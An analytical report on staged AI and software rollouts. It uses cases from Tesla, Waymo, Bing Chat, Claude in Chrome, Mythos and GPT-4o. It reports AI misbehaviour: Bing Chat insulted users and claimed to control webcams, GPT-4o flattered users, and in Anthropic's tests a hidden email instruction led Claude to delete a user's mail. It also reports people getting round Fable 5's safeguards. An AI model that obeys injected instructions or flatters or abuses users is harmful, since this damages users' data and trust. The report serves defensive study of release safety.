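A feature that changes a metric by 2%, affects one user in ten and reaches a quarter of them has a risk of 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0005. The people responsible for each metric set the highest risk they will tolerate. The formula sets minimum values for the share of users affected and the share reached, so that a terrible experience counts as too risky even if few people have it. A sequential test is run every day to find the largest step (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of users) that keeps the risk within the limit.

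LinkedIn tuned the test to favour speed. It allows up to a 20% chance of wrongly passing a risky feature but only a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a safe one, because the company has other ways of catching bad experiments. If the test is still undecided after seven days, it recommends going ahead. These settings may be sensible for a new button, but a company worried about serious harm would want the opposite, since a test may be undecided only because the group was too small.

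Xu, Duan and Huang make a good case against staying small for too long. If a feature reduces revenue by 1%, testing it on 10% of users for two weeks would not detect the loss, yet would lose as much revenue as releasing it to everyone for 1.4 days. Testing it on 50% of users for two days would detect the loss, and would lose only as much as one day of full release. When they replayed 484 past experiments, the system expanded 71% of them to half the users, in about half the time staff had taken. It stopped the other 29% as too risky, though many of those were probably meant to change users' behaviour.

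Zhao, Liu and Deb compared three kinds of schedule at Uber. A time-based schedule takes fixed steps, such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% on successive days. A power-based schedule exposes enough users to detect a fault of a chosen size. A risk-based schedule resembles the harm budget. They ran 200 trials of each on data from a real release, once unchanged and once with an artificial fault averaging 5%:

| Schedule | Hours to detect the fault | Hours to full release if there was no fault | Faulty releases that exceeded the loss limit |
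|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slower | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based, faster | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based schedule came close to its target of exceeding the limit in only 10% of trials. It was also the fastest, although other settings could change the order. Zhao, Liu and Deb still advise companies to begin with fixed steps, which are easier to understand and safe enough for most business purposes. Uber's production system, which can roll back a faulty feature automatically, has carried out thousands of releases and doubled the speed at which features reach users.

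The harm budget, LinkedIn's SQR and Uber's schedules all use half the users as a natural stopping point, because two equal groups give the most precise comparison. LinkedIn advises staying there for at least a week. For the chatbot with 500 million users, a week at half the users would add 75,000 cases, whereas a canary release to 287,000 users could have revealed the fault after 86 cases.

### Methods for language models

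Researchers have begun to adapt sequential tests to language models, mostly to detect changes in behaviour rather than to choose how many people to expose. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that checks whether a modified model behaves differently from the original by more than a chosen tolerance. The tolerance matters because almost any update changes a model's answers somewhat. In trials on toxic language and translation quality, the test needed only hundreds of prompts. Engineers can therefore run it before a release, but it will miss harms that appear only in conversations the prompts don't cover.

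Companies often have a second language model grade the first one's answers, and a change in the grader can look like a change in the product. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares ways to tell the two apart. When nothing had changed, a common test repeated over a moving window raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. An older method designed for continuous monitoring raised few false alarms but detected a subtle increase in the grader's leniency only 8% and 40% of the time. The sequential test kept false alarms within its limit and detected the changes.

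The comparison is harder still because the users' questions, the documents a model searches and the tools it uses can all change during a release. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as a search for the moment when behaviour changed, balancing false alarms against delay in detecting it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* points out that when a company retrains a model in response to new kinds of question, the same shift may have corrupted the new model's training data.

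An agent that updates itself could also change during its own canary release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes forbidding such changes or treating each new version as a new candidate. Otherwise, results from the first hundred users may not reliably predict what the next thousand will get.

### The price of waiting

A staged rollout delays good releases as well as bad ones. Let p be the chance that a release is bad, h the harm it would then do per user per week, and b the weekly benefit per user if it is good. Staging for one week costs (1 − p) × b for each user who has to wait. It saves p × h × w, where w is the number of weeks a bad release would last if everyone had it. Ignoring the few people in the canary, staging pays if:

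h / b > (1 − p) / (p × w)

If a bad release has a 5% chance and takes one week to detect under either a limited release or a full launch, limiting exposure is better only when the harm per user exceeds 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times the benefit. If a full launch would take four weeks to diagnose because there is no control group, the threshold falls to 4.75. The chance of a bad release matters as much. With one week to detect it in both cases, the threshold would be 99 at a 1% chance and 4 at a 20% chance.

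In the chatbot example, the extra harm falls on only 3 users in 10,000. Staging is therefore worthwhile if preventing one case matters more than making about 63,000 people wait a week for the new version, or about 16,000 people under the four-week assumption. Few people would object to that delay if the new version only had a slightly better writing style. Delaying an urgent safety repair would matter much more, which could justify a quick release.

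The four weeks are an assumption, but a control group makes diagnosis much easier. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) reports that staged releases without a control group can typically detect only changes of about 10% or more, while controlled experiments can often detect changes below 1%. The rise from 0.15% to 0.18% is a 20% increase, so a company might notice it fairly soon even after a full launch. A 5% increase would still add 37,500 cases a week, but the company might never distinguish it from ordinary variation. A canary with about 4.3 million users in each group, under 1% of the total, could detect that increase and would cause about 320 extra cases.

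Some companies may refuse to weigh a suicide against a week of better answers. *RADE* (2026) proposes choosing how to deploy a language model by subtracting the expected cost of ordinary failures from the model's benefits, while setting separate limits on harms that nobody can price. A company could use the break-even formula for slow replies and clumsy prose, and set a fixed limit on anything worse.

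### Harms the algorithms miss

A week-long test can't measure harm that takes a month to develop. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and such attachment could easily take longer to develop than a canary release lasts. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month after everyone else has moved. This preserves a control group for detecting slow effects, but about 95% of users already have the new version, so it does more to limit how long harm goes unnoticed than how many people are affected.

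The algorithms also count only the harms somebody has chosen to measure. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in an A/B test even though it made the model flatter users. LinkedIn watches more than 100 metrics. To limit false alarms, it requires stronger evidence from most of them, so a single unexpected warning has to be very clear before it stops a release.

The calculations also assume that what happens to one user doesn't depend on which version other people have. That assumption works for a video that fails to play. But if a new chatbot has a weakness that lets people extract dangerous instructions, a canary of 287,000 may contain nobody who finds it. After a full launch, one person could find it and post the method online for millions to copy. The rate of harm per user would then rise with the number of users, which estimates from the small group would not have predicted.

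## Tesla's driving software, October 2021: a fault reversed within about a day

In October 2021, Tesla released a faulty version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, test software that drives the car while the owner supervises, and began withdrawing it less than a day later. The fault could make cars brake for no reason, which is much easier to notice than a chatbot slowly encouraging dependence. US law treats a safety defect in a car's software as grounds for a recall, so Tesla had to file a dated account with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

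### Who received the new version

Tesla had limited earlier versions of the beta to roughly 2,000 people, most of them employees or devoted owners, according to CarScoops (2021). It then began admitting other owners based on a safety score, calculated from how often each car recorded events such as hard braking, aggressive turning and forward-collision warnings. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (2021), Tesla planned to release version 10.2 first to about 1,000 owners with perfect scores of 100, wait several days, and then release it to owners with scores of 99 and below if all went well.

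This was a staged rollout to a group that Tesla had deliberately skewed towards careful drivers. Such drivers are presumably quicker to take over when the software makes a mistake, which reduces the harm from each fault. They may also make the software look safer than it would be with other drivers.

Version 10.3 extended the beta to drivers with a safety score of 99 (Nedelea, 2021, *Tesla FSD V10.3 Is Out For Drivers With Safety Score Of 99*). Tesla's internal testers had found that it handled some left turns at traffic lights worse than before, and the company delayed the release to fix that (SlashGear, *Tesla Pulled The Latest FSD Beta From Owners' Cars Today*), but the testers missed a more dangerous fault.

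### From release to repair

The timeline comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla wrote and NHTSA published, and from an amended version that NHTSA received in December. Tesla gave parts of the day rather than clock times.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 23 October, late | Tesla releases the new version |
| Sunday 24 October, morning | Owners begin reporting false collision warnings and unexpected braking |
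| Within hours | Tesla cancels installations that haven't happened yet. On affected cars it turns off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restores earlier software, or does both |
| Sunday evening | Engineers reproduce the fault, find its cause and write a correction |
| Sunday night | Engineers test the correction |
| Monday 25 October, morning | Tesla starts sending out the corrected version, and turns warnings and braking back on in cars that install it |
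| Tuesday 26 October | Tesla decides to conduct a recall |
| Friday 29 October | Tesla files its report, with 17 cars still lacking the correction |
| Friday 12 November | Every affected car has the correction |

Tesla first counted 11,704 affected cars and later 11,728. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

The fault began in the link between two computer chips. They could lose contact when one was coming out of a low-power state, as the car woke from Sentry Mode (in which it watches its surroundings while parked) or a similar standby mode. The neural networks that interpret the camera video then ran less consistently and could assign nearby vehicles a negative speed. The car might respond by issuing a collision warning or braking hard, and a driver behind might run into it. The fault therefore also put at risk people outside the 11,700 cars, who had not volunteered to test the software.

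Turning off automatic emergency braking in the interim kept cars from braking for phantom vehicles, but it carried its own risk because they also wouldn't brake automatically for real ones. Tesla evidently judged that a day without the feature was safer than a day with a faulty one, which seems reasonable given that it had picked these drivers for their caution.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced on Sunday that the company was "rolling back to 10.2 temporarily", but Tesla North (2021) reported that owners received Tesla's ordinary production software, without FSD Beta. That frustrated some testers but removed the danger. In its recall report, Tesla refers to the "nearest available version".

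### Why it was quick

Tesla knew from its software records exactly which cars had the faulty release, and could change the software on all of them over the internet. It could also cancel the update for owners who had not yet installed it.

The fault was also easy to recognise without a control group, because a driver whose car brakes on an empty road knows at once that something is wrong. Once engineers knew about the sleeping chip, they could reproduce the fault on demand and check whether the correction prevented it. Google's advice to roll back first and repair later still applied, and Tesla did both at once.

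Tesla apparently made less use of data from its cars to detect the fault than it could have. The recall report attributes the discovery to customers, 39 of whom complained over two days. Tesla was already counting collision warnings and hard braking in each car to calculate safety scores. An automatic trigger could have compared those counts in cars with and without version 10.3, and might have gone off early on the first morning. Neither version of the recall report mentions such a trigger.

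A smaller first step would probably have revealed the fault too. The 39 complaints came from 11,728 cars, or about 1 car in 300. If Tesla had started with 1,000 cars, as it planned for version 10.2, the same rate would have produced about three complaints in the same two days, with less than a tenth as many cars exposed. Three reports of unexplained braking should be enough to stop a release. Musk defended the public beta by saying it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions" inside the company (NDTV, 2021). He was probably right, and that is a reason to test on some members of the public, but it doesn't explain why Tesla needed so many at once.

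### What the law added

Eleven days before the faulty release, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla about a September software update meant to help cars detect the lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. Tesla had sent out the update without filing a recall. NHTSA reminded Tesla that a manufacturer must file one within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect.

Tesla learned of the braking fault on a Sunday and filed a recall report that Friday, the fifth working day. It called the recall voluntary, but a manufacturer must file once it determines that its cars have a safety defect, even if it has already repaired almost all of them. Without that requirement, the public evidence might have consisted of Musk's posts and complaints from some owners, and nobody outside Tesla would know about the chips or the last 17 cars.

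Parts of the recall process look odd for software. Tesla planned to post letters to owners on 28 December, more than six weeks after the last car had received its correction. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has argued that recall procedures don't suit software that improves continually. The complaint about letters is fair, but the filing is little burden to a company and gives outsiders dates they can check against later events.

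A recall report is the manufacturer's own account. Tesla's doesn't state how many times cars braked unnecessarily, for instance. The regulator can demand more information. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident involving a school bus, which software each car was running, and whether the company had withdrawn the old version. Failing to answer could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

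### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop arm and flashes its red lights. Waymo's cars had long included a feature that made them move aside if they were blocking a bus. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus to treat itself as an obstruction and drive on while children might be crossing.

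Waymo didn't deploy the release broadly until mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. The delay may have been too short, or the first group of cars too small, to reveal the fault. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the company later linked 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks to the fault, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a test on 5% of the fleet would have taken about 12 weeks to produce one citation. Close monitoring could have found the problem sooner, because citations miss many incidents, but this fault was far rarer than Tesla's.

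Waymo's monitoring recorded the incident of 22 September, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. A car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus the same day, and a local television station broadcast a video of it (WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). The regulator opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company decided on 30 October to send out an urgent fix, and updated all 3,067 affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. It completed the fix 56 days after the first known incident, whereas Tesla began its repair about two days after releasing its faulty version. Waymo filed its recall report on 10 December.

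The fix didn't end the incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed it. Updating the driving software could not correct an assistant's mistake, so a company that wants to limit exposure has to treat the people who support a system as part of it.

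In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported finishing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, which suggests improvement. But Wilson reports that Waymo refused requests to limit its service near schools while children were getting on and off buses. Such a limit would have reduced the danger immediately, whatever the cause.

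Waymo has been more willing to restrict its cars elsewhere. After seven of them entered freeway lanes with active construction near San Francisco on 18 May 2026, it restricted freeway driving the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so Waymo had no recent version that was obviously safe to restore, and removing the feature was the practical alternative. Waymo began updating the 3,871 affected cars on 16 June and started returning them to freeways on 25 June.

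This repair didn't solve the problem either. Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. It updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but on 9 November three cars drove into lanes closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Its recall of 19 November covered 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month.

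### What doesn't carry over to chatbots

Reversing a release should be easier for a chatbot than for a car, because the company doesn't have to wait for 17 owners to install an update. Confirming that a repair worked is harder, because a chatbot may give a harmful answer only occasionally, while Tesla's engineers could trigger their fault whenever they liked. If a fault remained in 1 conversation in 10,000, running 1,000 test conversations overnight would have about a 90% chance of missing it. Waymo's trouble with freeways is probably a closer comparison, because road closures vary and a car that handles one arrangement of cones may misread the next.

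A chatbot company also has no obvious equivalent of the safety score, which let Tesla choose drivers who seemed likely to handle a mistake well. To choose users who could safely receive bad advice about their health or marriage, the company would have to judge their state of mind, and the people most at risk might be hard to identify. Vehicle recall law doesn't cover chatbots either, although some AI developers must now report serious incidents.

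The largest difference is who can see the fault. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, so the school district could count violations without relying on Waymo. Outsiders don't see most chatbot conversations, and the user may be pleased with an answer that harms them.

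## Two limited pilots: Bing Chat in 2023 and Claude in Chrome in 2025

Some chatbot faults are obvious to users. In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot insulted people, and several of them published the conversations. Microsoft had released it only as a limited preview and could restrict it quickly. But testers in India had complained about an earlier version nearly three months before, and the executive in charge didn't know about the complaints.

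### Bing Chat and the five-turn limit

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 as part of its Bing search engine (Microsoft, 2023). People joined a waiting list to use it, and a little over a week later the preview had testers in more than 169 countries. At first, testers could talk to the chatbot for as long as they liked.

Some long conversations went badly. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the episode, reports that the chatbot told a reporter from The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams. The chatbot also told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, and insisted that he and his wife didn't love each other.

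Microsoft gave its explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to match the user's tone, so a user who argued with or provoked it could get a hostile reply. Microsoft thought most people would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

The same post reported that 71% of users had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs up. An average like that is a poor way to detect rare hostile replies. If 1% of rated replies had been hostile and users had disliked all of them, the approval rate would have fallen by at most one percentage point.

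Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and its reply) and each person to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier messages from the model's context. Before the limit, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so it made little difference to most people.

The cap on conversation length left the same model running, so it wasn't a rollback. Microsoft could impose the cap without fully understanding the fault, knowing only that the trouble came late in conversations. But the cap also ended long conversations that were going well, and many testers asked Microsoft to allow them again.

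Microsoft raised the limits the following week, to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023) reports further increases to 10 and 120 on 8 March, 15 and 150 on 14 March, and 20 and 200 on 27 March. By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, according to *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023).

Within four weeks of the cap, conversations could again reach the length at which Microsoft had located the problem. The company said it was improving the model in the meantime. With the first increase, though, it cited data showing that six turns would cover most people's normal daily use, which doesn't show that longer conversations had become safe. Raising the cap in small steps was still sensible, because a fault that returned at ten turns would have appeared before anyone could reach thirty.

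### The complaints from India

In *The new Bing and Edge*, the post announcing the first increase, Microsoft said that its internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate sessions. It wrote that finding unusual cases like these was "the very reason" for testing with a limited group of the public.

That is a good argument for a preview, but Microsoft had already run one. It began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, according to Matsakis (2023). On 23 November 2022, a user there wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, then called Sydney, had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). According to the forum posts, when asked how to give feedback on its performance, the chatbot answered "I am perfect and superior" (Bloomberg, 2023). The software developer Simon Willison (2023) noticed that the thread predated ChatGPT by a week and showed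 all the same misbehaviour people were then seeing in Bing. He linked to an archived copy, which is still available although the forum is not.

Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what the complaint was about, and asked whether it was "regarding a Bing issue". In February Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, said that the company had run Sydney in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis reports that he later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked a few complaints in its analysis.

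Microsoft pointed out that the tests in India had used earlier models, so fixing Sydney in November might not have prevented the trouble in February. But the complaints would have given the team a reason to test long arguments before the launch, or to launch with a cap on conversation length. Microsoft imposed the cap 86 days after the forum post. Limiting the tests to a few markets had reduced the number of people the chatbot abused, but it did not help Microsoft detect the problem sooner, and Microsoft then expanded the release.

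Matsakis thought executives could be excused for not reading a few forum posts. She found their surprise harder to excuse, since Microsoft had released a chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and taken it offline within a day, after it began posting racist abuse. Her view of the forum posts seems a bit generous, because a small test of a rare fault should produce only a few reports. A company that can't get those reports from the support desk to the engineers is missing most of the benefit of testing on a few people first. A simple remedy would be to have somebody on the team read every complaint, plus a random sample of the longest conversations, before each release to more users.

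### A browser agent for 1,000 subscribers

Anthropic knew which fault worried it most before it began the Claude in Chrome pilot. Claude in Chrome is an extension for Google's Chrome browser that lets Anthropic's Claude model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms using accounts the user is already logged in to. On 26 August 2025, Anthropic gave it to 1,000 Max plan subscribers. It asked for volunteers who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive.

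The worry was *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests, in which an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails while processing the inbox.

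Anthropic ran 123 such test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios. The new defences reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. Both figures are for a mode in which Claude worked without asking permission at most steps, so a careful user who approved each action would have had more protection. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, the defences reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

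A failure rate of one attack in nine is high for software with access to somebody's email. Willison (2025) had written two days before the announcement that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed", though he gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its post to the risks. That failure rate is a good reason to begin with 1,000 people, and to ask what Anthropic knew each time it let more people in.

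### The evidence for each enlargement

The dates up to December 2025 come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

| Date | Who had access | Evidence of safety that Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% of test attacks succeeded, down from 23.6% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | No attack figures in the release notes |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | No attack figures in the release notes |
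| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% of attacks succeeded in a new test of the best model |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | "Months of real-world testing" |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, no longer as a trial | 0% to 0.3% of attacks succeeded in a harder test |

The November test used a program that combined known attack techniques and had 100 attempts in each simulated setting. With the original safeguards, 10.7% of the attacks that Claude Sonnet 4 encountered succeeded. With improved safeguards, the rate was 2.0% for the same model and 1.4% for the newer Opus 4.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from the safeguards, chiefly better software for spotting injected instructions, and the rest from the newer model. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had made the extension's default model in October, was the most vulnerable of the four models it tested, at 2.4%.

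If attacks succeed independently at these rates, a user of the original version would have an even chance of falling victim after about six attacks, and a user of Opus 4.5 with the new safeguards after about 49. Anthropic acknowledged that a success rate of around 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

By August 2026 Anthropic had replaced an older test with stronger attacks from professional testers, because no attack in the older test succeeded against its newest models. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of the new attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 when all the safeguards were running, and that 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios the company judged low in severity.

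On the harder test, 16.7% of the new attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had in November 2025. That is more than ten times the November figure of 1.4%, though the two aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the way it graded results. The November figure measured how well the product resisted the attacks Anthropic had thought of by then, and attackers keep devising new ones.

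The pilot's own contribution is harder to judge. Anthropic said it would use real attacks on testers to train its defences, and it now lists real-world monitoring as one source of its attack library. But the figures it published for each expansion came from staged attacks and did not include a count of incidents among users. Even a pilot without incidents would have proved little. By the rule of three, no incidents among 1,000 users is consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 1,000. Criminals also have little reason to plant hidden text on a website to reach only 1,000 people, so the danger to each user could grow as the product became popular.

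Anthropic also could not rely on complaints. Bing's testers could read the chatbot's insults on their screens, but a user may never find out that their agent followed instructions hidden in white text on a white background and forwarded their emails to a stranger.

### What a single run can touch

An agent's blast radius includes the accounts, files and people that one run can affect, as well as the number of users. A pilot with 1,000 users limits only how many people can have an accident, so Anthropic also needed to limit how bad each accident could be.

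The simplest is permission for each website. If the user has given Claude access to a calendar but not an email account, an injected instruction in a calendar entry can't easily reach the email. In the pilot, Anthropic also blocked categories of sites, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks before opening financial sites, while the other two categories remain blocked.

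At the start of the pilot, Claude had to ask the user before publishing something, making a purchase or sharing personal data. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude now needs approval to download a file or enter sensitive information, even on a website where the user has allowed all actions. The guide prohibits some acts, including creating accounts and permanently deleting files or messages. Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about purchases. The guide lists them as prohibited, but according to *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude asks the user first.

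Asking the user to approve every action also works poorly, because people soon approve without reading, much as engineers start to ignore a canary that raises too many false alarms. Anthropic's current solution is a classifier, a separate program that compares each proposed action with what the user asked for and blocks those that don't match. If the user asked for replies to meeting requests, it should stop Claude from forwarding the inbox to an outside address. The browser side panel now starts in this mode, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. Users can go back to approving actions themselves. They can also skip approvals, but then nothing automatically checks what Claude does.

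Anthropic gave the agent more freedom at the same time as it gave more people access. In September 2025, when it expanded access to 10,000 users, it also let the agent work on longer tasks in the background. In November, when it expanded access to all Max subscribers, it added scheduled tasks and an option to approve a whole plan once. Better defences may well have justified both steps. But if attacks on users had risen after one of these dates, Anthropic would have had trouble telling whether the new users, the new features or new attackers were responsible. Google's engineers avoid overlapping canaries for the same reason.

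### Acts that a rollback can't reverse

Suppose a new version of a browser agent starts buying the wrong things, and the company switches everyone back to the old model within five minutes. The switch stops the agent from repeating the mistake, but it doesn't undo the orders already placed. Cancelling them depends on each shop's returns policy.

Messages are harder to undo, because the recipient may have read them. The user can apologise or explain, but can't make a client forget a price that the agent quoted by mistake. If the agent has sent confidential documents to an attacker, the attacker can keep copies whatever happens to the model. A deleted file can be recovered only if it is still in the trash or somebody made a backup. Each repair takes a new action, often by someone outside the AI company, and requires a record of what the agent did, which restoring the model weights doesn't produce.

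To be useful, safeguards for acts like these have to operate beforehand, either by requiring a person to confirm the act or by making it reversible. Anthropic's ban on permanent deletion makes deletion reversible, since users can still recover an email that Claude has moved to the trash. An email program could similarly hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them.

Users can also limit the possible damage. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, health or government accounts. This is good advice, though it gives up some of the convenience that made the agent attractive. Users have a strong reason to follow it because, according to Anthropic's safety page, they are responsible for everything Claude does in their name, including messages and purchases.

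### Claude Mythos Preview: choosing users by name

Both pilots started with people who had signed up, and OpenAI later planned something similar with opt-in alpha tests. Anthropic instead selected the users of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model when it was announced on 7 April 2026. It offered the model to about 50 organisations under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after the programme, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners.

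Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, explains that the company restricted Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wanted defenders to use this ability to repair their software before attackers could use it to break in. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. Anthropic also held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before it allowed wide internal use in February.

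As with OpenAI's later preview of GPT-5.6, the danger came from the model working properly, so safety depended on who had access and whether Anthropic could keep everyone else out.

Limiting Anthropic's Mythos model to fifty organisations could not entirely prevent unauthorised access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day the model was announced and had used it regularly since, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside suppliers, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fifty organisations can have thousands of employees and contractors, any of whom might leak a login.

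The defenders got some of their head start. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the slow part. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, each of which had to meet security requirements. Anthropic also acknowledged in the announcement that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

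A week later, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it has safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. When a request touches a dangerous subject, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, in effect a rollback for a single question. The safeguards must have been nearly ready on 2 June, but outsiders had had little chance to test them.

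On 12 June Amazon told White House officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so in June it cut off everybody. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the order. A company can limit access based on who people are only as precisely as it knows its customers.

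Critics also object that such limits give power to whoever draws up the list. The Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, argues that restricted releases concentrate control of AI in a few companies and government agencies and draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable software. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, points to cybersecurity start-ups and allied countries that had counted on having the same tools as everyone else. The worry about competition is reasonable, because two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and a smaller rival without the model would have been at a disadvantage.

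Anthropic chose its June partners partly by how much damage an attack on them could do, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a defensible way to reduce harm, but it favours large organisations almost by definition. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports that after the launch, Anthropic began letting partners share their findings with other companies and the public, which gives them some of the benefit without access to the model.

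Even the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. The case for restricting access weakens as competitors catch up, and Anthropic expected many of them to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access, which is fairer than waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. In December 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2* was still available only to organisations Anthropic had vetted, while the public used the same underlying model with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2.

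## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its replacement by GPT-5

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI had first tried the new version on a small group of users in an A/B test, and they had liked it.

OpenAI published the fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2025) compared it to a good outage post-mortem, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality.

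### The checks before launch

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. It describes four kinds of check before such a launch:

| Check | What OpenAI looks at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, using fixed sets of test questions | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Spot checks by experienced staff, known as "vibe checks" | Whether the replies feel helpful and respectful | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
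| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious people, plus answers about subjects such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it |

A flattering model can harm people who have no intention of misusing it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery, but none of the checks measured it, including the safety evaluations that could block a launch.

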